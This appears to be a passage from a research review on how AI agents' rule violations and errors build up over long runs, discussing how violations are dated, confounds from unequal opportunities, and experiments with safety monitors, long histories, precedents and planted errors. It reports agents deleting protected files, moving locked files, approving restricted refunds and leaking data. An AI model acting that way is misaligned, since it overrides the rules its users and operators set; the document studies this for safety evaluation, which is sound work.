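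Some benchmarks can't show where violations tend to fall in ordinary work because their designers influenced the positions. Wang and colleagues made most of HINTBench's unsafe runs by inserting failures into safe runs at one to three sampled points, so the positions of the benchmark's 978 risky steps mostly reflect how they built it. Lin and colleagues tested their monitor on SafetyDrift, a collection of runs in which risk builds up before a violation. The monitor's successful alerts came an average of 3.63 steps before the first hazardous step, so in those runs the first hazardous step came, on average, at about the fifth step or later. But a benchmark about gradually rising risk will contain late hazards whether or not they are common in ordinary work.

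### How the dating rule can create lateness

A violation often develops over several steps, and researchers have to choose which step to record as its date. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *StepSafe*, trained a monitor that judges each of an agent's actions before it takes effect. They gave every unsafe run three dates:

- The signal is the first action that shows concrete intent or preparation for the violation.
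- The boundary is the first action that is itself unsafe, because it carries out, attempts or materially enables the forbidden behaviour.
- The harm is the first action that does the damage, for example by leaking data or irreversibly changing something outside the agent.

The three dates often fall on different steps. Of the 2,402 steps in the first stage of the monitor's training, 286 came at or after the signal but before the boundary.

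*MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) presents a monitor for agents that operate phones. It dates a violation to the step that commits it. In its example, a user asks an agent to transfer money to someone whose number is in a chat. The agent reads the number at step 2 but selects the wrong recipient at step 6. It presses "Send" at step 8 and "Confirm" at step 9. Only "Confirm" moves the money, so the violation happens at step 9. This table applies both sets of rules to the transfer.

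| Dating rule | Step |
|---|---|
| Signal | 6 |
| Boundary | 6 or 8, depending on whether selecting the recipient "materially enables" the transfer |
| Harm | 9 |
| Commit step | 9 |

Dating violations to the commit step helps a monitor avoid interrupting legitimate work. Zhang and colleagues criticize an earlier monitor, OS-Sentinel, for dating risk to steps that many harmless tasks share, such as opening an app. In their test, OS-Sentinel blocked 57% of harmless runs at least once. The same AI model blocked only 8% when they gave it their own detailed instructions.

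The commit step is less suitable for studying escalation, because the agent may have made the decisive choice several steps earlier. Suppose the agent in the transfer example had received an error message at step 7. An analyst who dated the violation to step 9 might conclude that the error contributed to it, although the agent had already selected the wrong recipient. The agent still had two more steps to notice its mistake before confirming, so it is best to record the choice and the failure to correct it as separate events.

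The distortion is larger when an agent commits all its work at the end. Suppose an agent works on a document for 40 turns and publishes it in the last one. In 80 of 1,000 runs it adds confidential data, equally often in each quarter of the run.

| Turns | Violations dated to the addition | Violations dated to publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 20 | 0 |
| 11–20 | 20 | 0 |
| 21–30 | 20 | 0 |
| 31–40 | 20 | 80 |

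The conduct is identical in both columns, but the right-hand one looks like a sudden breakdown at the end.

An analyst must date opportunities by the same rule as violations. An analyst who dates violations to publication should count the 1,000 publications as the opportunities, which gives a rate of 8%. If the analyst instead counts every turn at which the agent handled confidential data, the rate will be zero for three quarters of the run and then jump.

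Failed attempts can move the recorded dates of a violation further apart. Gu and colleagues count an attempt at an irreversible operation as the harm even if it fails, whereas Zhang and colleagues count an action only if the app's records show that it took effect. If an agent tries a forbidden deletion at turn 12, gets an error and succeeds at turn 30, the violation falls at turn 12 under the first rule and turn 30 under the second.

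### When violations cluster in the same runs

An analyst might ask whether runs with an early violation are more likely to have a later one, instead of plotting violations by turn. Differences in opportunity can mislead here too. Suppose that, of 1,000 runs, 500 have four opportunities in each half and the other 500 have none. The agent breaks the rule at 10% of opportunities, independently each time, so each half of a run with opportunities has a 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, chance of containing a violation.

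| Type of run | Number of runs | Runs with a second-half violation |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunities, violation in first half | 172 | 59 |
| Opportunities, no violation in first half | 328 | 113 |
| No opportunities | 500 | 0 |

A second-half violation occurs in 59 of the 172 runs with a first-half violation (34%) and in 113 of the 828 runs without one (14%). The gap looks like escalation, but it arises because every run with a first-half violation had opportunities, while most runs without one had none. No violation influenced another. Among the 500 runs with opportunities, the chance of a second-half violation is 34% whether or not the first half had a violation.

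The same question arises with the task errors that Rahman and colleagues measured. In software engineering, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. These figures pool different runs, so some of the gap, and in principle all of it, could come from hard tasks with many errors. If 12% of software runs had a 40% chance of error at every step and the rest had no errors, the two rates would be almost exactly 3.0% and 40.4%, even if errors within each run were independent.

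That mixture is too extreme to be the real explanation. With a 40% chance of error at every step, more than nine in ten first mistakes would come within the first five steps. Rahman and colleagues found them spread widely. Their AI judges also attributed 61% of mistakes in the last third of runs to earlier mistakes, compared with 42% in the first third. Errors therefore probably lead to further errors, but the thirteenfold gap overstates the effect if runs differ in difficulty.

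An early violation can also create later opportunities. For example, an agent that opens a forbidden password file can then misuse the password. The first violation makes the second possible, but this is not state-dependent escalation, because the agent may be no more willing than before to violate a rule when it has the opportunity.

### From long tasks to errors that influence each other

Researchers sometimes infer that errors depend on each other from how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) drew this inference about task success, not rule violations. They tested ten open models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, grouped by how long a person would need to complete them.

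| Human time | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% |
| 5–30 minutes | 59.8% |
| 30–120 minutes | 50.5% |
| 120 minutes or more | 52.1% |

Under the constant-hazard model, a task with four times as many steps should have a success rate equal to the fourth power of the original rate. Qwen3 30B succeeded in 75.8% of attempts at the shortest tasks. Khanal and colleagues assumed that the 30-to-120-minute tasks had about four times as many steps, which gives an expected success rate of 33.0%, but the actual rate was 22.2%. They also cited Mistral Nemo, whose success rate on the 5-to-30-minute tasks was 12.1%, compared with an expected 28.6%. They concluded that errors are positively correlated, because an agent that has made a mistake tends to persist in it.

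The other results don't support a general pattern of this kind. By the same calculation, eight of the ten models did better on the 30-to-120-minute tasks than the fourth power predicts. Mistral Nemo reached 12.1% against a predicted 8.2%, and Mistral 24B reached 62.6% against a predicted 29.5%. On the 5-to-30-minute tasks, six of the ten did worse than predicted. A slower decline than predicted does not prove that errors are independent either, since a mixture of easy and hard tasks can make the hazard appear to fall.

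The result for Qwen3 30B also depends on the assumed number of steps. If the longer tasks had 5.4 times as many steps, rather than four times as many, independent errors would give the observed 22.2%. In the paper's software examples, a short task takes 4 to 6 steps and a long one 15 to 25, so the ratio could be from 2.5 to just over 6. Document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls. The average score for document processing, which includes credit for partly completed tasks, fell only from 0.74 on the shortest tasks to 0.71 on the longest.

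Positive correlation between failures would also raise the chance of an error-free run. Suppose two steps each fail 10% of the time. Both succeed in 81% of runs if the failures are independent, and in 90% if the failures always coincide, because the same number of failures falls in fewer runs. An appendix to the paper gives an upper bound on the chance that every step succeeds, but this bound falls as the correlation rises. When the two failures always coincide, the bound is about 75%, which is below the true 90%, so the derivation must be wrong.

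Agents can recover from some mistakes, but one mistake might still lead to more, which would make recovery less likely and reduce task success. Success rates alone are not enough to distinguish this from long tasks being harder at every step.

Khanal and colleagues also report that the share of GLM-4.5 Air runs that ended before the agent completed the first subtask rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest. They treat this increase as direct evidence of correlated errors, but an agent that fails at the first subtask has had relatively little time to accumulate errors. A simpler explanation is that long tasks are harder from the start. The researchers also stopped any run that used more than 120,000 input tokens, a limit that long tasks are more likely to reach.

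Late opportunities can lead to the same mistaken inference about violations. If the runs in the 1,000-run example ended at turn 30, 2% of them would contain a violation. If the hazard per turn stayed constant, that share would rise to 2.7% for 40-turn runs, but the true figure is 7.8% because three of the four opportunities come in the last ten turns.

### When early opportunities hide escalation

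Real escalation can stay hidden if most opportunities come early. An agent might start a job by deleting old data and setting permissions, then do routine work that seldom involves either. Suppose each of 1,000 runs has three opportunities in turns 1–10 and one in turns 31–40, and the agent is three times as likely to break the rule at each opportunity in the later turns. Both sets of turns would then have about the same number of violations.

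| Turns | Opportunities | Rate per opportunity | Violations | Rate per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 3,000 | 1% | 30 | 0.3% |
| 31–40 | 1,000 | 3% | 30 | 0.3% |

The rate per turn is the same at the start and the end, so a chart by turn would show no escalation. If the rate per opportunity had only doubled, the rate per turn would have fallen from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the agent would have appeared to improve.

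This matters when an operator extends the run. Pooling all the opportunities gives a violation rate of 1.5%, so the operator would expect a 17% chance of at least one violation over the next 12 opportunities. At the 3% rate the agent had reached by the end of the run, the chance would be 31%.

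## Experiments that separate opportunity from escalation

Labour economists face the same problem. People who have been unemployed are more likely than others to be unemployed again, and James Heckman, in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (1981), distinguished two possible reasons. Under true state dependence, the first spell changes a person's later prospects, perhaps because skills fade or employers become wary. Under spurious state dependence, the first spell has no effect, and the pattern arises because some people have lasting, unmeasured disadvantages that make them more likely to be unemployed at any time.

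State-dependent escalation is true escalation. In the earlier example, 34% of runs with a first-half violation had another in the second half, compared with 14% of the other runs, only because half the runs never had an opportunity for violation.

To show that past events raise the chance of a violation, researchers have to compare decisions that differ in those events but share everything else that matters:

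- the model, the task and the instructions
- the opportunity, meaning the same rule, the same tools and an equally tempting forbidden action
- the position in the run, including how much text comes before the decision
- circumstances that change during a run, such as a deadline or a full disk

To test whether an earlier event affects a language model's later decision, researchers can copy a run up to that decision, change the event in one copy, and have the model continue from both many times. This comes close to giving one subject two different pasts, which is impossible with a person. Several of the available studies use designs that rule out fewer alternative explanations.

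### Comparing calls within the same run

The weakest design only observes what agents do. *Capable but Unreliable* uses this design on records from the Toolathlon benchmark, in which 22 models each attempted 108 tasks three times, with tools such as calendars, email and databases. A tool was on the path for a task if more than half of the successful runs by other model families used it. Overall, 18.1% of calls were off the path, and the paper found that one off-path call made the next 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off the path too.

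Rahman and colleagues pooled different runs when they compared steps that followed a right step with steps that followed a wrong one. The Toolathlon analysis instead gives each run its own baseline in the regression, so it controls for any stable difference between runs, such as a harder task or a more erratic model.

This control introduces a small bias in the other direction. Suppose 5 of a run's 25 calls are off the path, in random order. The chance that the next call is off the path is 4 in 24 (17%) after an off-path call and 5 in 24 (21%) after an on-path call. The regression would give a gap of about minus 4 points even though one call has no effect on the next. The runs in the study had about 23 pairs of consecutive calls each, so the true gap is probably a few points larger than 22.7.

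However, a separate baseline for each run does not control for changes within the run. An agent might read five web pages in a row with a tool that few other successful runs used. That is one decision but five off-path calls, and in the regression, the earlier calls would appear to make the later ones more likely. Retries have the same effect, and agents retried the failed tool after about 47% of errors. An analyst could reduce this problem by counting consecutive calls to the same tool as one step.

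The study also tried comparing each run before and after its first off-path call. This failed a standard check, because runs that left the path early already had lower path scores beforehand. The study interprets this as gradual drift, but the way the score is calculated would produce the same pattern without any drift. Until its first off-path call, a run has used only on-path tools, so its score is the share of on-path tools it has used so far. Runs that leave the path early have had less time to use those tools, so they score lower.

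An off-path call need not break a rule or even be a mistake. A regression on the previous call also misses influences that take longer to appear. Wang and colleagues, who described the agent that renamed itself "Alex Turner", used an AI annotator to trace the causes of task failure in 95 runs. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap before the failure became visible was 67% of the run. Looking only at the steps just before the failure would miss most of these causes.

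### Adjusting for exposure

In the file-locking task, Mouseli and Moayedi plotted violations per eligible command at each turn. No violations occurred before the first change to a lock, which came after the second command. After that change, the rate kept rising for agents that did not reason and stayed low for agents that did. The number of eligible commands cannot explain the rise, because the rate is measured per eligible command.

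But later turns were also harder because the agent had more to keep track of. By the seventh turn, the background job had changed three locks without reporting their new state. To allow for this, Mouseli and Moayedi looked separately at files whose lock had not changed since the start. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 12.8% of its eligible commands on these files and Qwen3.5-9B in 10.1%. With reasoning, the rates were at most 0.4% and 1.7%, respectively.

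The violations at unchanged files also came only after the first lock change. Mouseli and Moayedi suggest that the announcements may interfere with how the agent uses facts that still hold, but they did not test this. The lack of violations in the first two turns may mean little, because in an example they print, the agent spends those turns changing directory and listing files, neither of which could break the rule.

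We should also expect a rise because each successful move takes an unlocked file out of the folder, while locked files stay because the system refuses to move them. Locked files therefore make up a growing share of those that remain. Suppose a folder holds two unlocked files and one locked file, and a careless agent repeatedly picks a remaining file at random. Its chance of picking the locked one is 33% at the first command, 44% at the second and 65% at the third, although it is equally careless each time. Dividing by eligible commands does not correct for this, because later commands are more likely to hit a locked file.

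In Mouseli and Moayedi's experiment, Qwen3-8B without reasoning had a violation rate of 28.5% in sixteen-turn runs with seven lock changes, compared with 22.8% in eight-turn runs. Most of the increase came from the later turns. The longer runs had more turns, more text and more lock changes, and Mouseli and Moayedi did not test which of these caused the increase.

Another experiment isolated a single lock change. It used saved runs in which the agent had written a correct note about a file's lock. Each run was made into two versions, identical except that one ended with an announcement that the lock had changed. In 75 of the pairs for each model, the file had been unlocked, so moving it was allowed in one version and a violation in the other.

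When Qwen3-8B had its notes but did no fresh reasoning, it moved the newly locked file in 31 of the 75 pairs. Across these pairs and 75 others in which the change unlocked the file, the announcement shifted its moves in the right direction by only 7 percentage points. Most of the new violations therefore arose because the rule now forbade something the agent would have done anyway. Fresh reasoning increased the shift to 33 points, but Qwen3-8B still moved the locked file in 21 of the 75 pairs.

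### The same choice at every step

Researchers can avoid unequal opportunities by offering the same choice at every step. Bogdanov and colleagues did this in their study of early claims, which they based on the Stanford marshmallow test for children. An agent received one marshmallow if it gave in early, which broke no rule, and two if it waited through all 20 steps.

Since 6.2% of agents gave in at the first step and 17.6% overall, the hazard averaged about 0.7% at each of the other 19 steps. The separate values for those steps appear only in charts, but Bogdanov and colleagues describe three patterns:

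- GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a low, nearly flat hazard.
- Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek 3.1 had a high hazard at the start that soon fell.
- Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had an early peak and a second rise in roughly the last six steps.

The average hazard can fall even if no agent becomes more patient, because the least patient agents leave first. Removing personas such as a child or someone who craves marshmallows largely eliminated the early peak in the hazard.

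The late rise is more informative because the average hazard could not rise if every run had its own fixed hazard. The hazard must therefore have increased within at least some runs of Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small, even though the incentive to wait also grew, since an agent had a much shorter wait ahead at step 15 than at step 1.

The study does not show what caused the increase. Each prompt stated how many minutes had passed, and the conversation grew longer at every step, so an agent could have responded to the stated time, to the amount of text or to its own repeated decisions to wait. Agents mentioned tiredness more often in late explanations than in early ones, but Bogdanov and colleagues warn that models may have learned such language from human writing.

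Seeing what others in the room had recently done had almost no effect on how often agents gave in. Of the agents who could see this, 82.7% waited to the end, compared with 82.2% of those who were alone. The study cannot show whether giving in once makes an agent more likely to do so again, because each run ends the first time the agent gives in.

All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B date from 2024. Current models may have quite different hazards.

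### The same task after a long conversation

Shen and colleagues, who proved the lower bound based on counting opportunities, also tested whether a long, harmless conversation makes agents break a rule. They wrote 103 scenarios involving tasks such as deleting files, sending email and making payments. In one, the user asks an agent to back up a file of experimental data and then delete it. Later the user asks the agent to resume the task. The agent completes the task unsafely if it deletes the file without a backup.

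The experiments varied the length of the history between the first and second requests, which was either short or about 6,000 tokens, and whether the second request repeated the rule. In the backup scenario, the long history was 84 messages on subjects such as Japanese writing and Bauhaus architecture. It contained no violation and no attempt to mislead the agent, and the original rule remained in the context throughout.

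This table gives the share of runs that ended in an unsafe completion, averaged over five repetitions of the 103 scenarios.

| Model | Short history, rule repeated | Short history, rule not repeated | Long history, rule repeated | Long history, rule not repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 9.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 8.9% |
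| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.9% | 9.7% |
| Qwen-3.6 | 5.8% | 5.8% | 0.6% | 9.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.5% | 4.1% | 2.5% | 31.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0% | 4.9% | 17.5% | 25.0% |

GPT-5.5's rate of unsafe runs rose only when the history was long and the second request did not repeat the rule. The wording of that request alone cannot explain the rise, because only 1.0% of runs were unsafe when the same request followed a short history. Different tasks or tools cannot explain it either, since all four conditions used the same ones. In 11.5% of matched pairs (95% interval 6.4% to 17.1%), GPT-5.5 completed the task safely when the request repeated the rule and unsafely when it did not.

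Llama-3.1-8B was an exception, because the long history led to many unsafe completions even when the request repeated the rule. Its figures also understate the problem, since it often failed to do the task. In the last condition, it completed the task in only 28.5% of runs, and 88% of those completions were unsafe, compared with 14% of GPT-5.5's completions. Shen and colleagues prefer to divide by all runs, because an agent that completes very few tasks can have an extreme rate among those few.

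A further test supports the explanation that agents had lost track of the rule. When software found the relevant rule in the earlier conversation and added it to the second request, Qwen3.5-4B's unsafe completions fell from 31.1% to 4.3%.

This is escalation in the broad sense, because earlier events raised the chance of a violation when the opportunity was equal. But the experiment used only two lengths of history, so it doesn't show whether the risk rises steadily or jumps at some point. It also doesn't separate the effect of the amount of text from the effect of the change of subject. A history of 6,000 tokens about the same files would help distinguish them.

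### The same item after a different decision

*Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* describes a test of the effect of one earlier decision. The agents were small models that run on a user's device and decide whether to carry out requests from a larger model in the cloud. The restricted item, such as an old file that a legal hold protected from deletion, was always seventh in a queue of ten.

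Each queue came in two versions that differed only in the third item. In one, the item was an ordinary file. In the other, it was a file that had also been under a legal hold until the legal department lifted the hold, so deleting it was correct. The one opportunity to break the rule therefore came at the same place in both versions.

These are the results for five of the 13 models. The safe rate is the share of runs without a violation.

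| Model | Safe rate after an ordinary item | Safe rate after a similar item with its restriction lifted |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 94.5% | 47.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 99.0% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.5% | 76.6% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 100% | 96.2% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 100% | 99.7% |

The safe rate fell in all 13 models, though for Seed-OSS-36B the difference was only 4 violations in 1,536 runs. The comparison included every run, even those in which the agent had not approved the third item. Dropping those runs might have left only the agents most willing to approve anything.

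In this comparison, the agent might be following its own earlier decision, or it might be influenced by reading about a lifted restriction. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers took runs in which the agent had approved the third item, changed that decision to a skip, and ran the model again from the seventh item. They left the rest of the history unchanged, including the notice that had lifted the restriction.

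After this edit, the agents became more likely to skip the restricted item too. Because agents often repeat earlier actions, the researchers made the same edit to an ordinary item for comparison, and this changed the skip rate at the restricted item only about a fifth as much. When they changed the earlier decision to asking the user, agents in the pooled test became more likely to ask about the restricted item. These results are strong evidence that the earlier decision mattered, not just the text around it.

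Another edit had more mixed results. The researchers deleted the third item from the history of runs that had ended in a violation. Compared with deleting an ordinary item, this removed 96% of the probability of the violation for Qwen3.5-9B but only 23% for GLM-4.7-Flash. Other causes therefore contributed much more to GLM-4.7-Flash's violations.

The agents seemed to misjudge the restricted item rather than knowingly break the rule. When the researchers asked for a one-word verdict before each action, most models that then approved the item wrote that it was allowed. Writing the correct status beside each item removed at least 87% of the effect.

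The hazard of a violation jumps after one decision on a similar item and then stays about the same. In a separate test, Nemotron-3.5 broke the rule in 6% of runs with no similar item, 54% with one just before the restricted item, and 63% with four. A single similar item eight places earlier still gave a rate of 59%. A regression that assumes the hazard rises steadily with turn number would therefore fit these results poorly.

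Similarity to earlier requests matters more than repetition. In queues of refund requests where the restricted refund was always $2,400, Qwen3.5-4B never approved the restricted refund when no similar refund came earlier. The model approved it in 14% of runs after correctly approving a similar refund of $210, and in 56% after correctly approving one of $2,150.

The main experiment was limited to 13 models small enough to run on one graphics card, all working without reasoning, and the agents had to infer the unstated rules. The effect still appeared with reasoning in a customer-service test where the agents' instructions included the rule. Nemotron-3.5 wrongly lifted a customer's suspension in 237 of 384 runs after correctly lifting a similar one, compared with 18 of 384 after a different kind of permitted change.

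### Planting errors in the history

The decision at the third item was correct, so the experiment does not show whether one mistake leads to more. Sinha and colleagues tested this by planting wrong answers in the running-total task, which measures arithmetic errors rather than rule violations. They varied the share of wrong totals and compared accuracy at the same later turn.

For this comparison to be fair, an earlier mistake must not automatically make later answers wrong. If a total is 10 too high and the model correctly adds the next number, the new total is still 10 too high. Sinha and colleagues therefore scored each change in the total instead of the total. A model that added correctly to a wrong total received full credit, so it had the same opportunity to be right regardless of earlier mistakes.

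Among models that answered without reasoning, accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of planted errors rose. The histories all had the same number of turns and the same format, so their length could not explain the drop. Larger models were no less sensitive to the planted errors.

In ordinary runs, a model with many past errors may have had harder numbers to add or may be worse at the task. Planting the errors rules out both explanations for the difference, because the researchers chose the error rate.

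The planted errors did not affect models that reasoned before answering, but reasoning agents in the customer-service test did respond to a correct precedent. No experiment has compared the two directly. One possible explanation is that a model can recalculate a sum from scratch, but may draw on how it treated a similar case when judging whether a rule applies.

### Past violations and other past events

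The experiments by Shen and colleagues and those on correct precedents show that agents can become more likely to break a rule even when nothing has yet gone wrong in the run. A narrower form of escalation requires an earlier violation, so it can affect the risk of later violations but not of the first.

Suppose an agent has 50 opportunities in a run and a 1% chance of a violation at each until it commits one. The run then has a 39.5% chance of at least one violation, regardless of how the agent behaves after the first. The expected number of violations per run is 0.5 if the chance per opportunity stays at 1% after the first violation, and about 2.5 if it jumps to 20%. If a harmless event after the tenth opportunity instead raises the chance per opportunity to 5%, the run has an 88% chance of at least one violation.

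An operator who stops every run at its first violation therefore prevents all the extra harm of the narrow form, but not a first violation that follows a long conversation or a correct precedent. To prevent that violation, the operator has to restore the rule, state each item's status or start a fresh session beforehand.

In another edit for the correct-precedents experiments, the researchers rewrote the record of the earlier item to show that a third party had handled it instead of the agent. This removed most of the effect in six of seven models, but not in a new kind of task, approving timesheets. For some models, a third-party record also lowered violations even when it concerned an ordinary item. Still, the result suggests that agents give particular weight to their own past actions.

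None of these experiments inserts a rule violation into an agent's history. The correct-precedents paper cites a study by Rodríguez Salgado (2026) in which unsafe actions written into the history steered models towards unsafe choices. A full test would start from one saved run and create three versions of the agent's history, each with a different outcome at the same earlier opportunity: the agent complied, it tried to break the rule but the system blocked it, or it broke the rule. The next opportunity would have to be identical in all three versions.

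The researchers would also have to undo the practical effects of the violation. If the violation was opening a forbidden password file, the agent would know the password only in the third version. The researchers could replace the file's contents with a useless password and then offer the same unrelated temptation in every version. If agents with a past violation still broke the rule more often than agents that had complied, the difference would be true state dependence. A comparison with the blocked version would show whether the violation had to succeed to have this effect or whether the attempt alone was enough.
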